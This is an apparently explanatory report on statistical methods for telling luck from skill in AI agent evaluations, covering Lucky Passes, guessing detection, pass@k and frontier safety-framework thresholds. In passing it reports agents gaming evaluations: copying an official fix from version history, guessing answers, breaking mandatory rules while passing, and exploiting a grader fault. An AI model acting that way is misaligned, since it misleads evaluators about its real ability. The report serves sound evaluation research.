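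AIVAT could in principle remove some of that noise too, but it would need the probability of each action. That probability is hard to calculate for a language model, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it bets. In the GTO Wizard matches, only the opposing program's strategy is known.

The correction also does not change the chance floor. On the panel with ten buttons, an agent that always presses the three leftmost buttons passes whenever the correct one is among them. If the evaluator records the correct position and uses an accurate value function, every adjusted result is exactly 30%, which is precise but reflects no knowledge of the panel.

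Provost and colleagues therefore included null agents. One that always folded lost 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands, while Grok 4 lost 60 ± 15.1 and GPT-4o lost 64.9 ± 15. Neither model's result was distinguishable from always folding, and three other models did worse. An agent that acted at random lost 285, so comparing the models only with random play would have made them all look skilled.

### One market, one run

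A live market offers neither repeated draws nor known odds. In autumn 2025, the AI lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight, in a contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
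| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

All six models faced the same market, so the contest was paired. But it produced only one pair of results for any two models, which is not enough to estimate how much the difference between them would vary from one fortnight to another. The same prices can also favour one trading style over another. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini tended more than the others to bet on falling prices. That tendency might have earned them more in a different fortnight.

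Luck alone could plausibly produce a winning gain like Qwen3 Max's 22%. Suppose six traders have no skill, and their accounts move independently with a standard deviation of 5% a day. Over 15 days, each result has a standard deviation of about 19%, and the best of the six gains about 25% on average. The four losses, of 42% to 59%, are harder to explain by chance under these assumptions, although larger bets would make such losses more common. Nof1's post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, acknowledges the small samples and short test period, and says the aim was not to declare a permanent best model from a single run.

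An evaluator could replay the recorded prices many times to measure how much each model's decisions vary between runs. Every run would still cover the same two weeks, which may have favored some models by chance, and newer models might have seen the prices in training. Testing the same models over many separate periods would give better evidence of skill, but the evaluator would have to wait for those periods to pass.

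## Can the record of a run show that its success was luck?

Evaluators can correct a poker result for luck because they know every card and its odds. A coding agent's run leaves a full record of commands, replies and edits, but no such list of chance events. The record can show that a run was disorderly or that its answer was easy to guess. But trying one fix after another until something works doesn't by itself make a pass lucky. Evaluators need new runs, or restarts of the old one, to find out how often the agent would pass again.

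### How a program identifies a "Lucky Pass"

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation*, tried to identify lucky successes from records alone. (Their AgentLens is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Podivilov and colleagues.) They analysed 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands scaffold, and 1,136 of the runs passed.

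A program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. On 192 steps where most annotators agreed, the program's label matched theirs 93.8% of the time.

The program then merges several passing runs of the same task into a reference. Where the runs take equivalent steps they share a path, and where they differ the path branches. A run never forms part of its own reference. The program compares each run with the reference and calculates a score from six quantities, each between 0 and 100:

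quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of steps on the closest reference path that the run also took. Stages, order and alignment measure whether the run had the same kinds of step, in a similar sequence, and matched individual steps in turn. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Coherence rewards progress from exploration to editing to testing:

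coherence = 100 × forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

A run with six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves within a stage and four blind retries gets 100 × 0.75 × 0.67, or about 50.

A pass that scores below 47 is a Lucky Pass. By this definition, 122 of the 1,136 passes (10.7%) were lucky, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The program sorts them into five types:

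| Type | Passes | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated its attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Made a partial repair that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Found a fix within eight steps and did not test it |
| Valid but unusual | 15 | Solved the task in a way the reference lacks |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Explored at length without focus |

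### Disorder is not the same as luck

Only the brute-force type resembles luck in the ordinary sense, and even then the agent may have learned from its failed attempts. A partial repair that passes weak tests would pass them every time. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made a correct one-line fix at step 6, saw the tests pass at step 43 and then kept reading files until step 100. The run was wasteful, but its success didn't depend on the extra steps.

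Lucky Passes were more disorderly than the best-scoring passes in some respects and less so in others. Redundant steps appeared in 57% of the best-scoring passes and 25% of Lucky Passes, and repeated cycles of actions appeared in 42% and 16%. The best-scoring passes were longer, so they had more opportunities for both. Blind retries wasted more steps in Lucky Passes, at 11.4 per instance compared with 2.7.

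The reference also puts unusual solutions at a disadvantage. On one task, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, repaired it and checked the repair, but scored only 37 because few of its steps matched the reference. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that leaving out the valid but unusual type lowers the overall rate to 9.4%. The rate also depends on which runs are used as references. It was 8.3% when the references excluded all runs by the model under test, and 9.2% when they also excluded Lucky Passes.

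The cut-off of 47 comes from a pilot set of 278 runs, where a threshold of 46.4 on a related score best separated passes from failures, so it has no direct connection with luck. The related score had different components and gave no points for the outcome, whereas the score used here gives every pass ten. On the main data, the related score was higher for a randomly chosen pass than for a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time. Disorder is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show how often a particular agent would pass a particular task.

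The label also depends heavily on the task. Ten of the 47 tasks account for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes, and 17 tasks have none. On the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, the Lucky Pass rate still ranged from 0% to 21.4% across models.

The task with the most Lucky Passes (16) concerns Requests, a Python library for web requests. According to the case studies, one agent passed it after writing only a script to reproduce the bug, and another passed without editing anything. That should be impossible, because SWE-bench tasks include tests that fail until someone repairs the code. Either the records omit an edit or the tests sometimes pass without a repair. Running a do-nothing agent several times would help show which explanation is right.

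Breaking rules is another fault that readers can find in a record, and it has little to do with luck because an agent can break rules and still succeed on every run. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks on τ²-bench broke at least one procedural rule, for example by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the right final state but violates mandatory constraints.

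### Would a Lucky Pass repeat?

The decisive check is the same agent's other runs on the same task. If the label identifies luck, agents should pass those other runs less often when the original run was a Lucky Pass than when it was an orderly one. The comparison should use the same model and tasks of similar difficulty, because otherwise hard tasks alone could explain the lower pass rate.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The AgentLens data contain about 4.8 runs for each pair of model and task, which should be enough for a first answer. All six Lucky Passes on the task scikit-learn-12585 came from Claude Opus 4.6, and all six were short fixes without tests. The model averaged about five runs per task, so these were probably most or all of its attempts. This suggests that its success on this task was repeatable rather than lucky, even though it was careless not to test the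 fixes.

The method also needs at least five passing runs to build a reference, so it cannot assess the passes most likely to be flukes, such as a single pass on a task that agents otherwise always fail.

Other studies offer mixed support for a link between how an agent completes a task and whether it would succeed again. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that chance errors in choosing tools accumulate and lead capable agents away from paths that work. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that agents succeeded more often when they chose the same tools in the same order on every run, while variation in the inputs they gave those tools made no significant difference. But agents can be consistently wrong. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a small model never solved 31 of 50 airline tasks, yet its actions on those tasks were about as consistent as on the ones it sometimes solved.

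### Searching the record for guesses

A visible guess is more direct evidence of chance than a messy process. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of runs and rate them on a four-point scale:

- **0:** The task makes success by guessing extremely unlikely.
- **1:** Guessing could work in principle but is unrealistic in practice.
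- **2:** There are so few plausible answers that guessing would often succeed.
- **3:** The agent clearly guessed or inferred the answer instead of doing the task, and this was enough.

The clearest problems were in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Some of its questions have few plausible answers, such as those that ask for the colour of a line or the label of an axis. Agents also guessed results that are common in scientific papers, such as a p-value below 0.05, without finishing the task. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires a program that outputs a digit from 0 to 9. An agent submitted a program that always returned the same digit, which failed, but such a guess has a 10% chance of success.

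People checked 79 of the 256 records in the test set. Their agreement with the models was 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of the records that people rated 2 or 3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 44%. About a third of each model's flags were false alarms. The reviewers could see the models' ratings, which may have increased the agreement.

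The scale mixes two questions, because a rating of 2 describes the task and a rating of 3 describes what the agent did. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the scanner gave most records at least a 2 because each question had only a few options. A 2 is a reason to measure the task's chance floor, not to reject the pass. Readers of a record can also miss guesses that the agent never mentions.

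Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many records a reviewer needs to read. If a reviewer who notices every problem finds none in 59 records, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all records have one (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). A reviewer who notices only half of the problems would need to find none in 119 records to be equally confident.

### Restarting a run from the middle

Rerunning a task from the beginning cannot show that one of an agent's successful runs on that task was luckier than another, because both started with the same probability of success. To find where chance entered a particular run, the evaluator can restart it partway through.

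*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of success at different steps in 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent passed in two to six of eight attempts. The researchers replayed the recorded commands up to a chosen step, then let the agent continue with new random draws and the steps remaining in its limit. They used about 331 continuations per run and took the share that passed from each step as the estimate for that step.

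In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, an ordinary file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from before the search passed, compared with none of 32 from after it.

The same method would work on passing runs, though Shen and colleagues did not map any. In a passing run, the probability of success starts at p and ends at 1, so the changes along the way add up to 1 − p. If the environment is not random, each change is how much better or worse the agent's action was than its own average at that point. A pass on a task with p = 0.3 therefore includes 0.7 of luck, however tidy the run looks. Restarting from points along the run shows which steps the luck came from, though rerunning the whole task is enough to measure the total.

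Restarts can also test whether the apparent mistakes in a record lowered the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues asked language models to mark the first mistake in each of a set of failed runs, with ten successful runs mixed in. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, while a human annotator marked one in only one of them. In the failed runs, the agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps that the four main models marked. A list of apparent mistakes is therefore poor evidence that a pass was lucky.

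Knowing what happened next can also distort a reader's judgement. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model judges systematically changed which step they blamed when they could see later steps. Whoever reads a record for signs of luck should at least not be shown the run's outcome.

Midpoint restarts take a lot of computation and do not always work. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, and 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. In simulations based on their measurements, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A study by He and colleagues examined 499 runs in which agents searched for the files relevant to a problem, and likewise found the effects of single steps too weak to locate with a feasible amount of computation. Restarts can more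 reliably show that an outcome was nearly settled by a certain stage.

### Changing a detail or the answer

An agent whose habits happen to fit a task, such as one that always presses the leftmost button, can pass every rerun and restart. To detect this, the evaluator has to change a detail that should not matter, such as the position of the correct button or the order of files in a list. If the pass rate falls to the chance floor, the agent's success depended on that detail.

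The evaluator needs repeated runs of both versions, because results can change on their own. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) ran 144 continuations twice without altering anything, and 10 switched between success and failure. The change between versions must also be irrelevant to the task. *SWE-Residual* (2026) compares success from a clean starting state with success from altered "residual" states, where a drop in success may simply mean that the altered state made the task harder.

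Other passes repeat because the agent found a copy of the answer. In one SWE-bench Verified run that Mohl and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, developed a controlled test for this kind of success. They gave agents 135 questions in three versions: one with only the permitted sources, one with an added source containing the correct answer, and one where that added source contained an incorrect answer instead. Each agent reached the sources in four ways, including through a search tool and a memory store.

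| Model | No added source | Correct answer added | Incorrect answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The gap of 19 to 26 points between the last two columns shows that success depended on the answer in the source. Both versions had an extra source, so its presence alone cannot explain the gap. A blind guess would be right equally often in both, so this test detects copied answers, not chance. The models ran at temperature zero, and an agent that copies a correct answer would normally pass again on a rerun.

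The experiment also shows a limit of reading the record. Luo and Peng tried a detector that looks for a single source containing both the question's words and the agent's answer. It worked well when one source gave the whole answer but did worse than chance when they split the answer between two sources. In the split case, correct sources still raised success by 12 to 15 points over incorrect ones.

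These are small, older models answering questions from Wikipedia, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents. Access to answers can also hide a difference in skill. Qwen2.5-32B led Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points with only the permitted sources, but trailed by 0.6 points, a statistical tie, when both had access to the correct answer.

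## What does one success in many attempts prove?

Evaluators often give an agent many attempts at a task and count the task as solved if any attempt passes. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Anthropic has reported results with 30 attempts per challenge and Google with 5 to 30. One pass proves only that the agent's success probability is above zero. Whether it is also evidence of skill depends on the chance floor, the number of attempts and how many other results the evaluator had to choose from.

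### Retries raise the chance floor

Suppose a task has 50 possible answers and one is correct. A null agent that guesses at random passes 2% of single attempts. With 50 attempts, it passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If it remembers which answers have failed and avoids them, it always passes within 50 attempts. The null agent should therefore have the same memory and number of attempts as the tested agent.

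Without that comparison, a high pass@k can hide how close an agent's success rate is to chance. If an agent's attempts are independent and its pass@50 on this task is 80%, it succeeds on only 3.2% of attempts, compared with 2% for blind guessing.

If guessing passes a task 5% of the time, an agent that only guesses has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even though Mohl and colleagues rate guessing as a minimal problem when it passes less than about 10% of the time. *ProxyThinker* (2025) avoids the problem by removing all multiple-choice questions before computing pass@k.

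### One task and forty tasks

Now take a task with a floor of 1% and an agent that makes ten attempts. If the agent has no skill and its attempts are independent, then

P(at least one pass) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

P(at least two passes) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

By the usual 5% standard, one pass is not enough to rule out luck, but two are. A lower confidence limit on the success probability leads to the same conclusion. For s passes in n attempts, the exact 95% limit is the 5th percentile of a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution, a standard formula that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also uses. One pass in ten gives a limit of 0.5%, below the floor, and two give 3.7%, above it.

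On a benchmark with 40 such tasks, an agent without the skill will solve an average of 3.8 tasks at least once by chance. It has a 98% chance of solving at least one task, and a 16% chance of solving the same task at least twice.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% standard by the number of tests, so each of the 40 tasks must meet a standard of 0.125%. Two passes are no longer enough, but three are, because the probability of getting them by chance is 0.011%. The correction keeps the chance of making even one false claim below 5%, but it misses some real successes.

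The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false claims among all claims made. The evaluator sorts the tasks by p-value (the probability of a result at least this good from luck alone), finds the last position i where the p-value is at most i × 5% / 40, and accepts every task up to that position. If four tasks have two passes each and the rest have fewer, the four p-values meet the 0.5% threshold at the fourth position, so all four tasks count. If only three tasks have two passes, their p-values miss the 0.375% threshold at the third position, so none of them counts.

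In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban applied this correction to 156 tests of whether lightly trained versions of a model had different strengths. Only four results remained significant. Without it, 156 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight false positives on average even if there were no differences to find.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent has any skill on the benchmark can pool the results across tasks. If each of 400 attempts has a 1% chance of passing by luck, an agent with no skill would average four passes and get nine or more only 2% of the time. Nine passes would therefore be good evidence of skill on some of the tasks, but wouldn't show which ones.

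### When every attempt fails

An agent that fails all n attempts may still have a substantial success probability. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent fails all ten of its attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. The "rule of three", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, approximates this limit as 3/n for n failures. It gives 30% for ten failures, but it quickly becomes more accurate as n grows (3% compared with the exact 2.95% for a hundred failures). An agent with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of passing at least one of its next ten attempts, so ten failures are weak evidence that an agent can't do the task.

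For a task with several steps, the limit also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps, where an agent has failed ten times at each step from a prepared starting point. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case is a success probability of about 8.8% per step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If it keeps its progress, the evidence supports the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at a step in real use than from the prepared starting point.

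Evaluators also can't reliably predict pass@100 from ten attempts per task. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts on 30% of the tasks. Its pass@100 is 70% if those tasks are impossible for it, but could be close to 100% if it has a small chance on each. Counting how many attempts passed on each task narrows the range, but often not by much. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts were compatible with results from 16 attempts per problem. Across four sets of mathematics and coding results, the highest compatible rate ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. Adding problems would not remove this ambiguity, because only more attempts per problem can distinguish problems the agent rarely solves from those it can't solve.

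### Picking the best result

Selection can also inflate a whole benchmark score. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five is on average 1.7 points (1.16 standard deviations) above the mean, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above. A developer who publishes only the best run can therefore report an improvement of this size without changing the agent. Averaging all five runs removes the bias and leaves a standard error of 0.7 points.

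Reporting the best run also favours erratic agents. Suppose one agent averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 59 with a standard deviation of 3. The best of five runs is 61.2 on average for the first and 62.5 for the second. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues compared methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the rankings changed with the number of runs. On one task, the method that looked worst with one run was the best with forty. That method is a good choice for someone who will make forty runs and keep the best program, but not for someone who will make only one.

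Picking the highest score from many agents on a leaderboard also tends to overstate the winner's ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this bias for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random and measured how far the winner's score on each draw exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, the average excess was 0.9 points. Subtracting it lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

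This correction assumes the tasks are a sample from a larger pool, so it matters for claims about new tasks. It can't show whether a developer ran the agent five times in private and submitted the best run.

Choosing the best agent separately for each task makes the result depend even more on luck. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of a model with different seeds and collected 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a copy as covering a problem if at least 10% of its answers were correct. Picking the best copy for each problem appeared to raise coverage 11.3 percentage points above that of the best single copy. When they shuffled the answers among the copies at random, the gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they chose copies using half the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap was only 2.0 points.

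### Giving the unchanged agent as many attempts

Many methods let an agent revise its approach after a failure and try again. The agent then benefits from the extra attempts as well as from any lessons it learns. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can give the same number of attempts to the same agent without letting it revise its approach.

*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional work. Its method revises the agents' written instructions after each failure, up to five times, and stops at the first pass, so a task can get up to six attempts.

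| Tasks solved, out of 87 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, one attempt | 35 | 34 | 30 |
| Original instructions, any of six attempts | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Revised instructions, up to six attempts | 59 | 54 | 54 |

Retries alone produced 55% to 67% of the apparent gain. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the remaining eight or nine tasks. With GPT-5.5, revision solved nine tasks that the retries missed, and the retries solved one that revision missed. If revision were no better than retrying, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The corresponding probabilities for the other two models are about 4% and 6%.

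The researchers also ran GPT-5.5's final instructions three more times on the 52 tasks it had first failed. The revised instructions passed an average of 22 tasks per round, compared with 7 for the originals, so most of the improvement lasted. A rival method, SkillRevise, had originally passed 17 of these tasks but now passed only 7.3 per round, hardly more than the unrevised instructions. Most of its apparent successes came from having more attempts. Neither check shows that the revisions would help on new tasks, because the method revised each set of instructions for the same task it was tested on.

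Other studies also find that retrying is hard to beat. In *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an agent answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. It got 36% right on the first attempt. Within five attempts, it reached 50% without notes on its earlier failures and 49% when it could read them, so the improvement is not evidence that it learned from the notes. Such notes do sometimes help. On a simulated shopping site, they raised GPT-5.4 nano's success within six attempts from 39% to 55%.

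Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that revising an earlier program used about six times as many tokens as writing a new one from scratch, because the model had to read the earlier work. With equal tokens, revising beat writing from scratch by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved one geometry problem. In the SkillsBench experiment, the method used 517 million tokens on GPT-5.5's initial failures, of which only 231 million went to running the tasks. An equal-token control would therefore have given the original instructions roughly twice as many attempts.

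More attempts also give an agent more chances to find a fault in the grader. In one of Oved and colleagues' scheduling tasks, the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. Once the researchers required every program to schedule all 300, the method's advantage over independent attempts using the same number of tokens fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

### Two readings of pass@k

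Researchers disagree about what a high pass@k means. On the favourable reading, it shows what an agent can do when someone can check its results and let it try again. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the measure to test whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning, even if that is not its most likely output. Critics reply that a large k rewards undirected sampling. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the favourable reading for moderate k, typically 2 to 32, but warns that with too many attempts, a model can reach the answer by chance through flawed reasoning.

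The disagreement matters for claims about training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually improves a model's first attempt, but with enough attempts the untrained model often solves as many problems or more. Yue and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the training only makes existing abilities easier to reach. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that the untrained model may be guessing. One of their sets of probability problems has only 30 distinct correct answers. The untrained model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but guessing randomly among those 30 answers would solve a given problem within 100 attempts 97% of the time.

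Cover@τ, a proposed replacement for pass@k, is the share of problems on which the model's success probability is at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 50, 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%, so the score depends mostly on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, the untrained model had at least a 20% chance of success on 14.9% of problems, but at least an 80% chance on only 1.1%. The best training method raised these shares to 33.6% and 23.3%.

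Cover@τ excludes guessing only if τ is above the success rate expected from chance and the evaluator makes enough attempts. With ten attempts, one lucky pass gives an observed success rate of 10%, so an estimate of Cover@0.1 counts the same tasks as pass@10.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two mathematics competitions for up to 1,024 attempts. A small language model judged the reasoning, and its mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. If a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 5% of attempts and the judge approves a tenth of those, there would be a 99% chance of counting at least one flawed solution as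 a success in 1,024 attempts.

The favourable reading fits tasks where the user can recognise a success, failed attempts do little harm, and a null agent with as many attempts almost never passes. For example, if a computer can check a proof, one success in a thousand attempts still yields a usable proof. The favourable reading does not fit questions whose answers only the evaluator knows, because a user with fifty different answers can't tell which is right. It also doesn't fit customer service, where the agent can't take back a wrong refund before trying again. For those tasks, the single-attempt success rate or Cover@τ with a high τ is more informative.

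Sometimes only the outcome matters, such as when an agent is trying to find a password. A lucky guess then counts as much as a deduction, and pass@k correctly measures how often the agent gets in within k attempts.

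## How should capability thresholds in safety frameworks treat chance successes?

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. Most contain capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as descriptions of abilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer may give it many attempts at related tasks, then decide what a few successes mean. Dismissing them as luck could lead to the release of a dangerous model, while counting every one could hold back a harmless model. How to treat them depends on whether the threshold concerns what a model can do given enough attempts, what it can do reliably, or what it adds to the tools people already have.

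### What the frameworks require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

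Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, fixed in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had reached a capability threshold. It also required a safety buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. The current policy calls for a reasoned argument instead and has no rule about repeated runs.

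OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score it chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence and can order "deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August.

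Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels and, in some areas, lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may move the threshold.

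In the EU, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, they define risk tiers, justify their criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They run lighter tests at trigger points, such as set amounts of training compute, and a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks the available data cannot fully settle. A provider could include its rule for counting successes in its risk acceptance criteria.

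The passages on measurement in the OpenAI and Google frameworks don't specify a number of runs either. Google's buffer covers progress between assessments, but chance variation in the test results needs a separate margin. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a 10% success rate on some task, and a model passes 4 of 100 runs. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 9%, just below the critical level. If the rate could double before the next assessment, the limit becomes 18%. For the limit to stay below 10% after a doubling, the model could pass at most one of 100 runs today, so two passes should trigger the alert.

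### Two recent decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for its upcoming Astra model. It had treated no earlier model as above High. GPT-5.6, for example, was treated as High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in self-improvement. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

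OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

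The announcement gives neither the number of attempts nor a rule for counting successes. A null agent that writes random code would practically never break into a hardened browser, so one verified success is enough to show that Astra can. But the danger depends on the success rate, because an agent that succeeds once in five thousand runs needs a thousand times as many runs per success as one that succeeds once in five. The threshold also requires success on "many" hardened systems, and two targets are only partial evidence of that.

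Anthropic (2026) faced a less clear case in February. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As OpenAI had in August, the company took a precaution without waiting for a firm answer. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

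### One result, three verdicts

Suppose an agent passes 6 of 100 runs on a dangerous task, and people with existing tools pass 4 of 100 attempts. Whether the agent has crossed a threshold depends on what the threshold says:

| Threshold | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent probably succeeds at least once in 50 attempts | 95% chance | Crossed |
| The agent succeeds on at least 90% of single attempts | 6% | Not crossed |
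| The agent does better than existing tools | 2 points better, with a 95% interval from 4 points worse to 8 better | Unresolved |

More runs would settle the question in the last row but would not reconcile the first two rows, because those concern different questions. A framework that describes an ability only as something a model "can" do does not specify which row applies.

### When an occasional success is a hazard

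If a user can afford many failed runs and can recognise a success, an evaluator should not dismiss rare successes as luck. The harm to a victim is the same whether or not luck played a part, as with a guessed password. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $20, someone who pays $6,000 for 300 runs has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Evaluations with few runs easily miss an agent that succeeds 1% of the time. With ten runs, it fails all of them in 90% of evaluations. With 30 runs, the number Anthropic has reported for some cybersecurity challenges, it still fails all of them in 74% of evaluations.

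To rule the hazard out, an evaluator needs far more runs than the attacker. Suppose an attacker can afford B attempts, and the evaluator wants to show that the chance of any success within them is below 5%. The highest acceptable success probability p satisfies (1 − p)ᴮ = 0.95. For n failures in a row to exclude it with 95% confidence, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithms gives

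n / B = log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58

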